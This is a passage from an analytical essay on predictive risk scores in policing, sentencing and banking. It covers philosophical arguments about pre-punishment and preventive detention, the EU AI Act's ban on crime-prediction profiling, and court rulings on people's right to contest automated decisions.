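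A larger trial in Chicago, reported in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024), randomly offered some of 2,456 men an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy. An algorithm selected some of the 2,456, and outreach workers or staff helping people leave jail selected others. The programme did not significantly reduce the main measure, an index of serious violence. But among men selected by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent, and the number of men who were victims of these crimes fell by 43 per cent. The researchers had planned to examine this group separately, which makes the result more credible, but another trial should confirm it. The gains were largest among the men whom the algorithm also rated as high-risk, so using human judgement and an algorithm together may select participants better than using either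 alone.

When the intervention is help, a missed case harms the subject more than a false positive does. Among people who went back to jail in Johnson County, white people were 50 per cent more likely than non-white people to have been selected for outreach. Rodolfa and colleagues calculated that using a different threshold for each group could equalise these chances without losing precision. American courts might object to thresholds that depend on race even when the aim is to offer help.

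The greater danger is that a programme meant to help people will be used to watch them. Chicago's list was also meant to prevent violence, but officers began using it to look for suspects. The Johnson County programme gave its lists to a mental health team rather than to the police. An agency that wants people to accept help should do the same, and should bar police from getting the names later.

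## The presumption of innocence and the freedom not to offend

Some people would object to detaining a man because of a forecast even if good trials showed that it reduced crime. They think it treats him as guilty of something he has not done and may never do. Their argument runs as follows:

- The state may coerce a responsible adult only if he has done wrong or poses a threat that he is answerable for.
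- Someone who has only been forecast to offend has done no wrong, and he may still choose not to offend.
- It is therefore unjust to coerce him on the forecast alone.

Critics have attacked both premises. Some say a person can deserve punishment for what he will do. Others point out that the state coerces some people who have done nothing wrong, such as carriers of infectious diseases.

### What the presumption covers

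In a criminal trial, the presumption of innocence means that prosecutors must prove guilt. In *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), the House of Lords called this duty the "golden thread" of English criminal law. The US Supreme Court held in *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979) that the presumption allocates the burden of proof at trial and does not determine the rights of people detained before it. A risk score is not an accusation of a past crime, so it does not conflict with the presumption in this narrow sense.

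In *Who Must Presume Whom to be Innocent of What?*, the legal philosopher Duff (2013) defends a wider presumption of innocence that also applies outside the courtroom. It reflects a general principle of civic trust, that people should treat each other as law-abiding unless they have reason not to. Duff thinks a person's role can limit this trust without removing it. For example, a probation officer may check where a convicted burglar was last night and still treat him as someone who can obey the law.

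Civic trust explains why a man could object to being on a police list even if nobody ever prosecutes him. But that trust is only a default, and officials still need to know what would justify withdrawing it.

### Punishing a driver before he speeds

The philosopher Christopher New argued in 1992 that punishing people before they offend might be acceptable. In his example, which Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells, a driver called Algy is going to break the speed limit at 10:31 tomorrow. He radios Ben, a police officer, and promises to pay the fine if Ben issues the ticket before the offence. If Ben waits, Algy will flee the country. Ben writes a ticket with tomorrow's date and cashes Algy's cheque, and Algy speeds as planned. New suggests that only our ignorance of the future, and not morality, may prevent us from punishing people this way.

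Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) explains that New relies on *retributivism*, the view that punishment restores a moral balance by making people suffer for their wrongs. If that is the purpose, it should not matter whether the punishment comes before or after the offence. A fine on Monday for speeding on Tuesday leaves the same balance as a fine on Wednesday.

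Saul Smilansky replied in 1994 that punishment must also respect people as agents who can change their minds. Until 10:31, Algy has a "window of moral opportunity" to decide to drive slowly. New answered that Ben respects Algy's choice by taking him at his word, and that waiting for a change of mind that Ben knows will never come would be an "empty gesture". He also argued that if a government could honour kamikaze pilots before they took off, it should be able to punish in advance too. This comparison is weaker, because harming people usually needs a better justification than rewarding them.

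In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman changes the example so that Ben jails Algy for a night against his will, which avoids any suggestion that Algy has bought permission to speed. Kaiserman considers the main objections and concludes that punishing someone in advance is not wrong in principle, though the right conditions are unlikely ever to arise.

One objection to advance punishment is that it cannot deter. A murderer about to shoot knows that nobody has punished him for this murder yet, so he has nothing to fear from advance punishment. Suppose police can punish 60 of every 100 murderers afterwards, could punish another 20 only in advance, and can never punish the remaining 20. Without advance punishment, a would-be murderer has a 60 per cent chance of being punished. With it, his chance is 80 per cent while he is deciding. When he is about to shoot, he knows he is not one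 of the 20 who are punished in advance, so his chance is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent, which is still higher than 60 per cent.

Kaiserman concedes that police could achieve that last effect by writing to the 20 people to say they know about the crime and will be unable to punish it. Anyone about to shoot who had received no letter would draw the same conclusion. But advance punishment would give people a stronger reason to avoid the plans and company that lead to murder.

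Roy Sorensen objects that a crime can justify a guilty verdict only by causing it, which a future crime cannot do. Kaiserman answers that a court can rely on a witness who heard a woman say she would kill someone the next day, even though the killing did not cause that testimony.

He also compares advance punishment with contract law. If a supplier makes clear that he will not deliver, the customer can often sue before the delivery date. But she has already suffered a loss because she needs to find another supplier now, and the court compensates her without condemning the supplier as a criminal.

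### What a perfect predictor would know

Suppose a machine that is never wrong forecasts that Mark will stab his brother on Friday. The police will not prevent the stabbing, whatever they try, because if they arrested Mark on Thursday and the stabbing never happened, the machine would have been wrong.

The police therefore cannot both punish Mark for Friday's stabbing and prevent it, because if they prevent it, there is no stabbing to punish. Kaiserman accepts a similar point about Algy. As long as Ben might still stop Algy, Ben does not know that Algy will speed. He can know it only after deciding not to interfere, perhaps because stopping Algy would mean watching him day and night, which would be out of proportion to a speeding offence. No decent police force would make that decision about a stabbing it could prevent. Advance punishment is therefore possible mainly for offences too minor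 to be worth preventing, and it also matters least if people escape punishment for these offences.

To prevent crimes, police need a different kind of forecast, such as that Mark would stab his brother if nobody intervened. In Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956), police arrest future murderers on such forecasts, and their chief admits that the prisoners are in a sense innocent. The forecast can still be true after the arrest, because it is about what would have happened without it. But nobody can check it, and it does not show that Mark has done wrong. Many ordinary people would have done terrible things under a dictatorship, and nobody punishes them for that. The police can charge Mark with conspiracy if the forecast is true because he has bought a knife and agreed a plan with a friend, but he has done nothing yet if it is true because his brother would have insulted him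 on Friday.

Even a perfect forecast would not show that Mark lacked a choice. People can have the ability to do something even when everyone knows they will not do it. Kaiserman therefore asks why the ability to choose otherwise should protect a person from punishment. He imagines a man, Algy, who owns a time machine but will never use it. Algy could go back and stop himself from speeding last week, but nobody would think this makes it wrong to fine him.

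This is a good reply to Smilansky if officials know what someone will do, but they almost never know. Most people at the bottom of the probation service's "very high" band for serious violence will use their freedom not to offend.

### Detention that is not meant as punishment

Governments usually say they detain dangerous people to prevent harm, not to punish them. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted this argument for detaining dangerous defendants before trial. Unlike punishment, prevention doesn't condemn a person for what he did and aims only to stop him from doing something in the future. Kaiserman agrees that preventive detention is not punishment, since there is no crime to punish.

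In practice, preventive detention can be hard to tell apart from punishment. In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man whom Germany had kept in preventive detention in a separate wing of an ordinary prison after his sentence ended. The court found the detention so similar to a prison sentence that it treated it as a penalty, which Germany could not extend retrospectively. In 2011 Germany's constitutional court required preventive detention to be clearly different from prison and aimed at the person's release.

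A government that only wants to prevent harm has no reason to make detention more unpleasant than safety requires, or to continue it once the danger has passed. How it treats detainees is therefore a fair test of whether prevention is its real aim. But better conditions do not answer the original argument, which concerns all coercion and not just punishment.

### Quarantine and innocent threats

A health officer may confine a nurse who has been exposed to Ebola, even though the nurse has done nothing wrong. This is a counterexample to the premise that coercion always requires wrongdoing or a threat that the person is answerable for.

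The philosopher Pereboom doubts that anyone has the free will needed to deserve punishment. In *Crime Protection and Compassion*, Pereboom (2021) justifies confining dangerous criminals by the right to defend oneself and others, and compares this with quarantine. Supporters of the comparison would confine only people who pose a serious threat, using the least restrictive measure that works. But quarantine does not depend on guilt, so the comparison could also justify confining a dangerous person who has never committed a crime.

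A nurse with Ebola can infect people without meaning to, while a man with a high risk score will hurt someone only if he chooses to. Her confinement can also end after 21 days, the longest that symptoms usually take to appear, but there is no similar period after which officials can know that the man will not offend. And if the nurse agrees to stay at home, officials may not need to force her.

Quarantine also creates a duty to compensate. The nurse gives up her freedom to protect everyone else, so it is fair for them to share the burden. Germany's Infection Protection Act, for example, entitles people to compensation for earnings they lose in quarantine. A government that defends preventive detention by comparing it with quarantine should pay the people it detains too. It would have to pay all of them, because nobody can tell which ones would have offended. Paying would also give the government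 a reason to detain fewer people.

Robert Nozick described a more extreme case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. You are at the bottom of a well, and someone throws a man down it who will crush you unless you destroy him with a ray gun. Many philosophers think you may do so, although he has done no wrong. Michael Otsuka disagrees, because the falling man is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander would be. Even if you may shoot him, his case differs from that of a man whom a model predicts will commit an assault within the next two years, because the man in the well is already falling, he cannot stop himself, and you have no other way to survive.

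### Conduct that makes someone liable to restraint

Legal philosophers have asked what a responsible person must do before the state may restrain him to prevent a future crime. *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (Ferzan 2011) starts from self-defence. An attacker cannot complain if his victim fights back, because his own conduct gave her the right. Ferzan argues that a dangerous person who begins a course of criminal conduct likewise gives the state the right to stop him. Police could then restrain a man who had bought a knife and followed his brother home, and legislators would not need to create a new offence covering ever earlier preparation. Ferzan thinks such early conduct deserves little punishment, if any.

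According to Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants*, Ferzan wants the state to prove the relevant conduct beyond reasonable doubt and to show that the restraint is necessary. A high score could not replace proof of conduct, because having a high score is not conduct.

Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, requires a conviction before the state can detain someone preventively. He argues that the state normally has to respect people as autonomous, which largely rules out locking them up for what they might do, but that a person can lose this protection for a time as part of a just punishment. On this view, a court could keep a violent offender in prison partly because of a forecast, but could not detain someone with the same forecast who had never been convicted.

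From 2005, courts in England and Wales could sentence offenders they considered dangerous to imprisonment for public protection. These prisoners served a minimum term, in some cases less than two years, and then stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that it was safe to release them. Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for people already serving it. More than 2,000 were in prison under it in mid-2025, including many whom the authorities had released and then recalled.

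In *James, Wells and Lee v. United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated three prisoners' right to liberty by not giving them access to the courses they needed to show that they had become less dangerous. If a conviction removes someone's protection from preventive detention, the court should state for how long when it sentences him, and the prison should give him a realistic way to earn release.

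### Defendants and drivers at a licence office

Defendants awaiting trial are a difficult case for these theories because nobody has yet proved that they did anything. Mayson imagines a state that uses a risk assessment tool to search the criminal records of people renewing their driving licences, and detains anyone with at least a 16 per cent chance of being arrested in the next six months. Most people would find this outrageous. Yet defendants whom a Florida tool classed as high risk also had a 16 per cent chance of rearrest over six months.

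The Public Safety Assessment flagged some defendants as high risk for violence although they had only an 8.6 per cent chance of being arrested for a violent crime within six months. Mayson reported that New Jersey allowed courts to detain defendants on the tool's recommendation alone.

She argues that the state should apply the same standard to defendants and to equally dangerous people who face no charge. A pending charge may be evidence that someone is dangerous, but a risk score can already include it. Counting it as a separate reason for detention would mean treating the defendant as guilty. Fewer than 70 per cent of felony arrests in the United States led to a conviction.

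Mayson considers a reply, based on Duff's work, that someone who has given others reason to distrust him might owe them reassurance and might therefore have to accept some restrictions. Duff thinks this could justify restraining a defendant who has shown a tendency to flee or to interfere with witnesses, but he does not think it justifies detention to prevent unrelated crimes.

Another reply is that the state would be partly responsible if it released a dangerous defendant who then hurt someone. Mayson answers by comparing the defendant with three other people held in custody: a nurse in quarantine, a witness detained to make her testify, and a juror kept apart during deliberations. If each committed a domestic assault a week after release, nobody would blame the state for letting them go, because it had no right to keep them. The reply therefore works only if the state already has a right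 to keep the defendant. *The Peter Parker Problem* (Ball, 2020) is named after Spider-Man, who lets a thief run past him and later learns that the same man has killed his uncle. Ball agrees that being in custody does not change how dangerous a person is, and looks to psychology to explain why people feel otherwise.

Mayson's argument is persuasive, although a government could respond to it by detaining more drivers instead of fewer defendants. The argument does not apply to detention that protects the trial itself, such as holding someone who has threatened a witness. Defendants are easier to detain because they are already in custody and have a hearing, but that does not make a 16 per cent chance of arrest a better reason to lock them up.

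The premise of the original argument should therefore be narrower. The state should not seriously restrict a responsible adult's freedom to prevent a crime he has not yet chosen to commit, unless his proven conduct has made him liable to such a restriction. Short, mild measures, such as a stop at a checkpoint, do not need this justification. A near-certain forecast of a massacre would be a reason to make an exception for a few days, but no existing model can make such a forecast about a person who has not begun to plan one.

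### Can a belief wrong someone?

Even if officials never act on a forecast, the person it describes may feel insulted that they believe it. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder defend a version of this complaint in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019). In their example, a man who has struggled with alcohol gets through a reception without drinking, but someone spills wine on his sleeve. At home, his wife smells the wine and concludes that he has started drinking again. Her evidence is good, but Basu and Schroeder think her belief wrongs him, even if she never mentions it.

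Critics reply that beliefs should follow the evidence, and that people cannot simply decide what to believe. Basu answers that the moral stakes can affect how much evidence a belief needs. The wife could ask her husband what happened before she makes up her mind.

This applies only partly to risk scores. A probation officer can accept that 7 per cent of people with a man's record will commit a serious offence without believing that this man will. If the figure is correct, the man can hardly claim a right that nobody know it. He has a better complaint if the label "very high risk" leads the officer to see him as an offender who has not yet been caught. The philosopher P. F. Strawson warned in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) about treating a person as something to be managed rather than someone to reason with, and an officer who looks only at the score may do that.

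But a wife and a probation officer owe a man different things. The officer's job includes thinking about what the man might do, even if the man would prefer to be trusted. Doxastic wronging is therefore a good reason to choose labels carefully and to listen to the man before deciding, but a weak reason to ban scores.

### The European ban

The European Union has turned part of the objection into law. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act prohibits companies and authorities from selling or using AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits and characteristics. *Profiling* means evaluating someone automatically from personal data. The examples of characteristics in the Act's introduction include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

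The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban does not apply to a system that helps a person assess someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". For example, if police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because both joined online chats about buying guns, they may use AI to investigate them. The exception resembles the distinction between statistical evidence and individualised suspicion.

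This example comes from the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding. The guidelines say that "solely" leaves room for systems that also use other information, as long as that information is real and substantial and makes a meaningful difference. They assess systems like these:

| System | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|
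| Terrorism forecast from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Yes |
| Forecast that a child will offend, based on the risk levels of siblings and friends | Probably |
| Tax crime forecast from dual nationality, place of birth and number of children | Normally |
| Map of where burglaries are likely | No |
| Score that helps a judge decide on detention before trial | No |
| Score that helps an official decide on early release | No |
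| Bank's fraud check to protect its own business | No |
| Forecast of tax fraud by a company | No |

The ban can cover a map of crime risk if police use it to judge a person. For example, if they add the burglary risk of a man's street to a forecast about him, the system is assessing an individual.

The guidelines are least convincing on recidivism scores. The exception appears to be about whether someone is involved in a particular crime, but the Commission also applies it to forecasts of later crimes. A burglar's conviction is an objective fact linked to the burglary he committed, not to one he might commit next year. Since every prisoner has a conviction, the ban could cover few recidivism scores under this interpretation.

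The Commission can reply that the judge or official considers other facts too, such as how a prisoner has behaved. The protection then depends on whether the judge or official weighs those facts or mostly follows the score. The guidelines cite a 2022 judgment on screening air passengers, in which the EU's highest court required staff to review each automated match individually, using objective criteria.

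The ban matters little for payments. It doesn't apply to a bank that looks for fraud to protect itself. It could apply to a bank with a legal duty to look for money launderers, but not if the bank follows the money-laundering rules, which specify what data to use and require a person to check the result. The ban mostly doesn't apply to vessel scores either, because it protects human beings and not ships or the companies that own them. The Act also excludes systems used only for defence or national security.

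### The campaign for a wider ban

In March 2022, the legal rights organisation Fair Trials and more than 40 other groups called on the EU to ban predictive systems in policing and criminal justice. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban that would have covered forecasts based on location and past criminal behaviour as well as profiling. After negotiations with national governments, the final ban left out forecasts about places, and a system can be exempt if it uses facts such as past criminal behaviour.

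Statewatch and Amnesty International still want these systems banned. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty's British branch reported that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used predictive systems and called for a ban in Britain, which the EU law does not cover. Both organisations argue that the systems learn from biased police records and undermine the presumption of innocence. Amnesty also objects to maps of likely crime, because people who live in the marked areas face more stops even if no one has scored them individually.

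In its guidelines, the Commission summarises the police's case that forecasts can help forces with few resources work more efficiently and deter offences before they happen. Police also have to set priorities, and without scores they would rely more on officers' hunches. London's police could add that the men on their V100 list have repeatedly been reported for violence against women, so leaving them alone also puts people at risk.

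The guidelines cite OxRec, which forecasts violent reoffending, as an example of a crime prediction system. The Dutch probation service was using it about 44,000 times a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation later found that its estimates of the risk of reoffending were wrong in a quarter of cases, that it relied on outdated data and that it could lead to discrimination. The Dutch justice ministry told the service to correct the tool or stop using it.

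The campaigners' case is strongest when a forecast leads to coercion. Banning every forecast would also stop agencies from using scores to decide whom to offer voluntary help, as Johnson County did with mental health outreach. But the police's case depends on forecasts making people safer, and the evaluation of Chicago's list found no such effect.

The EU law also has a gap that should concern both sides. Whether the ban applies depends more on whether a system counts as AI and what data it uses than on what officials then do to the person. The ban would not cover a list like V100, which uses no AI, however severely the police treated the men on it, though losing their freedom would harm them just as much as if the list had used AI.

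### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the ban on crime prediction. It added prohibitions on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent and on those that create child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

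The amendment matters more for systems that the ban doesn't cover. Systems that police and courts use to forecast offending generally count as *high-risk* under the Act, so they will have to meet requirements such as accurate data and oversight by trained staff. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that the delay includes law enforcement. Until then, a probation service may be able to use AI to support decisions on early release without breaching the ban or having to meet the high-risk requirements, although data protection and criminal procedure laws still apply.

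## Notice, challenge and compensation

European Union data protection law gives people some right to dispute decisions that software makes about them. The value of such a right depends on *contestability*, a person's practical ability to learn that someone has acted on a forecast, dispute the reasons and obtain a remedy. The men on London's V100 list have almost no such ability, because the police do not tell them they are on it.

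### What a person can dispute

A man who says that the police have the wrong person needs different evidence from one who says that a 7 per cent risk is too low to act on. The subject of a forecast may want to dispute any of these:

| In dispute | Example | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Another ship is using this ship's identification number | Mostly the subject |
| Input data | Police recorded one allegation twice | Both sides |
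| The model's validity | Nobody has tested the model on people like him | The authority |
| The threshold | "Very high" risk begins at 6.9 per cent | Anyone who knows the figure |
| Proportionality | The bank froze an account when a phone call might have been enough | Both sides |
| The final decision | The official ignored a job offer | Mostly the subject |

Laperruque counts at least three cases reported in the past year in which people spent months in jail because of a false face-recognition match, even though mistakes of identity ought to be easy to correct.

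Errors in the data are harder to challenge when the subject cannot see how they affected the score. In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a good record in prison but a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on the questionnaire, but he could not show how much it had raised his score because the developer kept the weights secret. The board released him the following year.

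Eric Loomis complained of the same secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. The state's Supreme Court rejected his argument that a secret formula made the sentence unfair. It reasoned that he could check his own answers and the public records used to calculate the scores, and that the judge would have passed the same sentence without the scores.

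The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports containing the score to carry written warnings. One warning was that nobody had yet completed a study of how well the tool worked on Wisconsin's population. These warnings are a poor substitute for a challenge, because they give a judge reason to distrust the score without indicating how much, and Loomis still could not find out whether the tool worked for people like him. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

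Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, had more success with a narrower argument. He objected to five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, because nobody had established that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known about the concern since 2000 but had not done the research to resolve it.

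The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because he had not proved that the tools were biased, and it did not ban them. But it declared that the prison service had broken the law, without requiring him to prove that any of his scores was wrong. That makes *Ewert* the better model for disputes about validity, since only the service had the records needed to test the tools.

One person can seldom change a threshold or rule that applies to everybody. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron described how programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's welfare software, which then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. In effect, the programmers had made new law without the public consultation that new rules normally require. American courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit. Citron argued that when one claimant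 wants an expert to examine the software, the court should also count the benefit to everyone else affected by the same error.

### Evidence against a forecast

Nobody can prove that he would not have committed an offence. If officials detain a man for two years because of a high score, his good behaviour during those years doesn't show that he was harmless. But he can still offer evidence that makes the forecast less likely to be true:

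- a fact that places him in a lower-risk group, such as a settled home
- an ordinary explanation for his conduct, such as a port's message telling a drifting ship to wait for a berth
- a change that removes the means or the opportunity, such as the sale of the ship
- a record of earlier occasions when he could have offended and did not.

A record of not offending when there was an opportunity can be strong evidence of innocence. Suppose a model gives a ship a 10 per cent chance of belonging to a smuggling gang, and gang ships carry drugs on half their voyages. The chance of finding drugs on any one voyage is then 5 per cent. Customs officers search the ship on three voyages, chosen at random, and find nothing. A gang ship would pass all three searches only one time in eight. Of 1,000 ships with this score, about 12.5 of the 100 gang ships would pass, along with all 900 innocent ones. The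 chance that this ship belongs to a gang therefore falls to 1.4 per cent, and the chance of drugs on its next voyage to 0.7 per cent.

A man in custody has few chances to offend, so he can't build up a record of passing them up, and it would be unfair to make him prove that he is safe. The authority should have to justify his detention afresh at regular intervals, and his challenge should succeed if he raises serious doubt about the forecast. He can also offer to accept a milder restriction, such as a curfew or regular visits, which may show that detention is unnecessary even if the forecast stands.

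### Notice and reasons

In November 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form he had misunderstood. This put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the No Fly List, which the US government uses to keep people it considers dangerous off aircraft. Two months later, police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport. She sued, but the agent learned of his mistake only in September 2013, when he gave evidence before the trial. If anyone had told Ibrahim what was on the form, an official could have corrected it in minutes.

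In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon ruled that the complaints procedure for the No Fly List was unconstitutional because it did not tell people whether they were on the list or why. The government then began telling American citizens and permanent residents whether they were listed and giving some of them an unclassified summary of the reasons.

It can be unclear who should give the reasons when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said its clients made the decisions.

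The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person. The German court had found that a low credit score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself a decision. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because the credit agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank generally would not know how the score worked.

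After this ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of three justifications: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must also be able to give her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. As the National Law Review noted, the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception. The woman had first complained to the data protection authority more than five years earlier.

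The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores, if banks in the EU nearly always stop the payments it rates as risky. That reasoning doesn't bind British courts, and the GDPR doesn't cover police and courts when they deal with crime. A separate EU directive requires at least a right to human intervention in their automated decisions.

An explanation of an automated decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge it, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the court's judgment that year in an Austrian case. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. What the company told her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal impossible to understand.

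According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles but does not have to hand over its algorithm. A complicated formula would not meet that duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result. This standard is practical because a customer who learns that another address would have got her the contract knows what to dispute. But the customer in this case had already won in an Austrian court in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still arguing about what the company had to tell her.

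### A reviewer who can act in time

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that a right to challenge automated decisions means little unless the law also sets out a procedure. They look for models in disputes that companies already handle in large numbers, such as complaints about credit card bills. An American card issuer must acknowledge a written complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until then it may not try to collect the disputed amount, so the company rather than the customer goes without the money during the dispute.

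By contrast, delay hurts a customer whose bank holds her payment, and an outside reviewer usually arrives too late. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer’s instructions over fraud concerns* (2026) describes a case in New Zealand in which a customer called Antonio asked his bank, on a Friday in January 2025, to pay $500,000 for gold. The bank refused because the sum was large, gold is a risky investment and a scammer had cheated him a week earlier. He called several times over the weekend, but the bank did not clearly explain its concerns, or say what evidence would settle them, until Monday. He sent the evidence promptly, heard nothing and arranged the payment another way on Tuesday. By then exchange rates had moved, and the gold cost him $5,000 more.

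The ombudsman found that the bank was entitled to refuse and did not owe Antonio the $5,000, though its service had been neither prompt nor efficient. He accepted the bank's offer of $1,500, which included $500 for lost interest. The decision on the refusal was sound, given the recent scam, but the decision on the loss is less convincing. If the bank had told him on Friday what it needed, he might have paid before the rate moved, so the late explanation may have caused at least part of the loss.

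Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service also sided with the bank in a complaint against HSBC. A business customer had ordered three international payments in August 2023, worth about €310,000 in total, and HSBC held each for between five and seven days. The customer's representative answered the bank's questions and spent several hours on the phone. The ombudsman accepted that HSBC's terms allowed it to stop payments for checks, and saw no evidence of unnecessary delay.

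After HSBC cleared the first payment, it held the second, which went to the same account, for another five days. Clearing the first should have made the second quicker to check, though it didn't prove the second was safe, since scammers often ask for more money. The ombudsman did not describe what staff had done on each day. A customer can't show that a delay was unnecessary without knowing what the bank did during it, so a bank that wants to defend a long hold should have to produce a record of its checks.

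These two decisions show that a held payment needs a reviewer inside the bank who can release it the same day, and an ombudsman to deal with any money owed afterwards, though they can't show how ombudsmen usually rule. Deadlines should be shortest where the harm grows fastest. After an arrest without a warrant, American police must generally get a judge to confirm within 48 hours that they had probable cause, and someone detained because of a forecast should not wait longer for a review.

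The reviewer also has to look at the case afresh. Citron thought officials who rely on software should explain in detail how they used its output, and should be trained about its errors. Without these requirements, a second official may read the same score and agree with it.

### Tips that police conceal

A driver cannot challenge an algorithm if the police tell him they stopped him for a broken light. Lawyers call it *parallel construction* when investigators find a separate legal ground for an action and leave the original tip out of their account to the court. Laperruque writes that this happened in the recent stops based on driving patterns or financial data, and that the real reason emerged only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. Chicago police training slides on face recognition advised officers: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence."

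American law lets police stop a driver for a traffic offence whatever their real motive, but that doesn't justify hiding the motive. Prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the accused, and they cannot pass on a tip that police never mentioned to them. Concealment also makes bad models harder to detect. If a search finds nothing, there is usually no trial and nobody asks why the police stopped the car, so failed tips are the least likely to come to light.

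Police have a better argument for hiding how an algorithm produced a tip than for hiding that the tip exists. An officer could write in his report that he acted on an algorithmic tip, and a judge could decide how much detail the defence needs.

### What banks may not say

The law sometimes requires banks to stay silent. A British bank that suspects money laundering reports it to the National Crime Agency. An employee who tells the customer in a way that could harm an investigation commits the crime of *tipping off*, which has a maximum sentence of two years in prison. If the bank asks for permission to make a payment, the agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days, and a court can extend that by several months. During this time the customer may hear only that the bank is carrying out checks.

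The suspicion can be slight, as English courts have held that a possibility that is "more than fanciful" is enough. In *Shah v HSBC* (2012), a businessman claimed more than $300 million from his bank, saying that its delays and silence had led the authorities in Zimbabwe to freeze and seize his assets there. After about five years of litigation, the High Court found that the bank's suspicion was genuine and that the bank had been entitled not to explain itself.

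The rule has a sensible purpose, because a launderer who hears of an inquiry will move the money. But it also denies an innocent customer the chance to clear up a misunderstanding with one document. It would help to end the secrecy once the agency has closed the matter, so that the customer learns the reason, unless a judge agrees that telling her would still do harm.

### Trade secrets and other reasons for secrecy

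Companies keep their formulas secret so that competitors can't copy them. Courts can protect that secrecy and still allow a challenge. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a New York parole case in which the prisoners' expert could examine COMPAS only under strict confidentiality terms. They also cite the law professor Rebecca Wexler, who argues that criminal courts should not let companies withhold evidence as a trade secret. She thinks judges should order companies to disclose the information to the defence and forbid the defence to share it. This seems right when someone's freedom is at stake, since a competitor gains nothing from what a defence expert reads under a court order.

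A stronger reason for secrecy is that people may cheat the model. A smuggler who learns the score that triggers a boarding can stay just below it, and a fraudster who knows that a bank checks payments over £1,000 will ask for £990. But this argument applies only to facts that people can easily change or fake. A man can't lower his age or erase his convictions, so a probation service gains little by hiding how much weight it gives them. Secrecy is sometimes also needed to protect informants. A woman might be in danger, for example, if a man on the V100 list guessed that she had reported him.

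If officials have to withhold information from the subject, someone else can examine it for him. In some national security cases, British courts use *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue against it. Once they have seen it, they can rarely speak to the person they represent, so an advocate may learn that a man visited a certain flat but be unable to ask him why. In *Secretary of State v AF (No 3)* (2009), which concerned restrictions on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. The EU court took a similar approach to trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case, where the company must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

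Independent auditors can examine the whole system, including its error rates for different groups, without revealing the formula to the public. They can dispute the model's validity or the threshold more effectively than any one subject can. But an auditor who samples a few hundred cases will probably miss a wrongly ticked box on one student's form, so an audit cannot replace an individual review. For a secret police list, an independent lawyer could argue against adding each person before the police do so, and the police could tell the person about the listing once it has ended and there is no danger to anyone.

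### Liability for stopping the wrong ship

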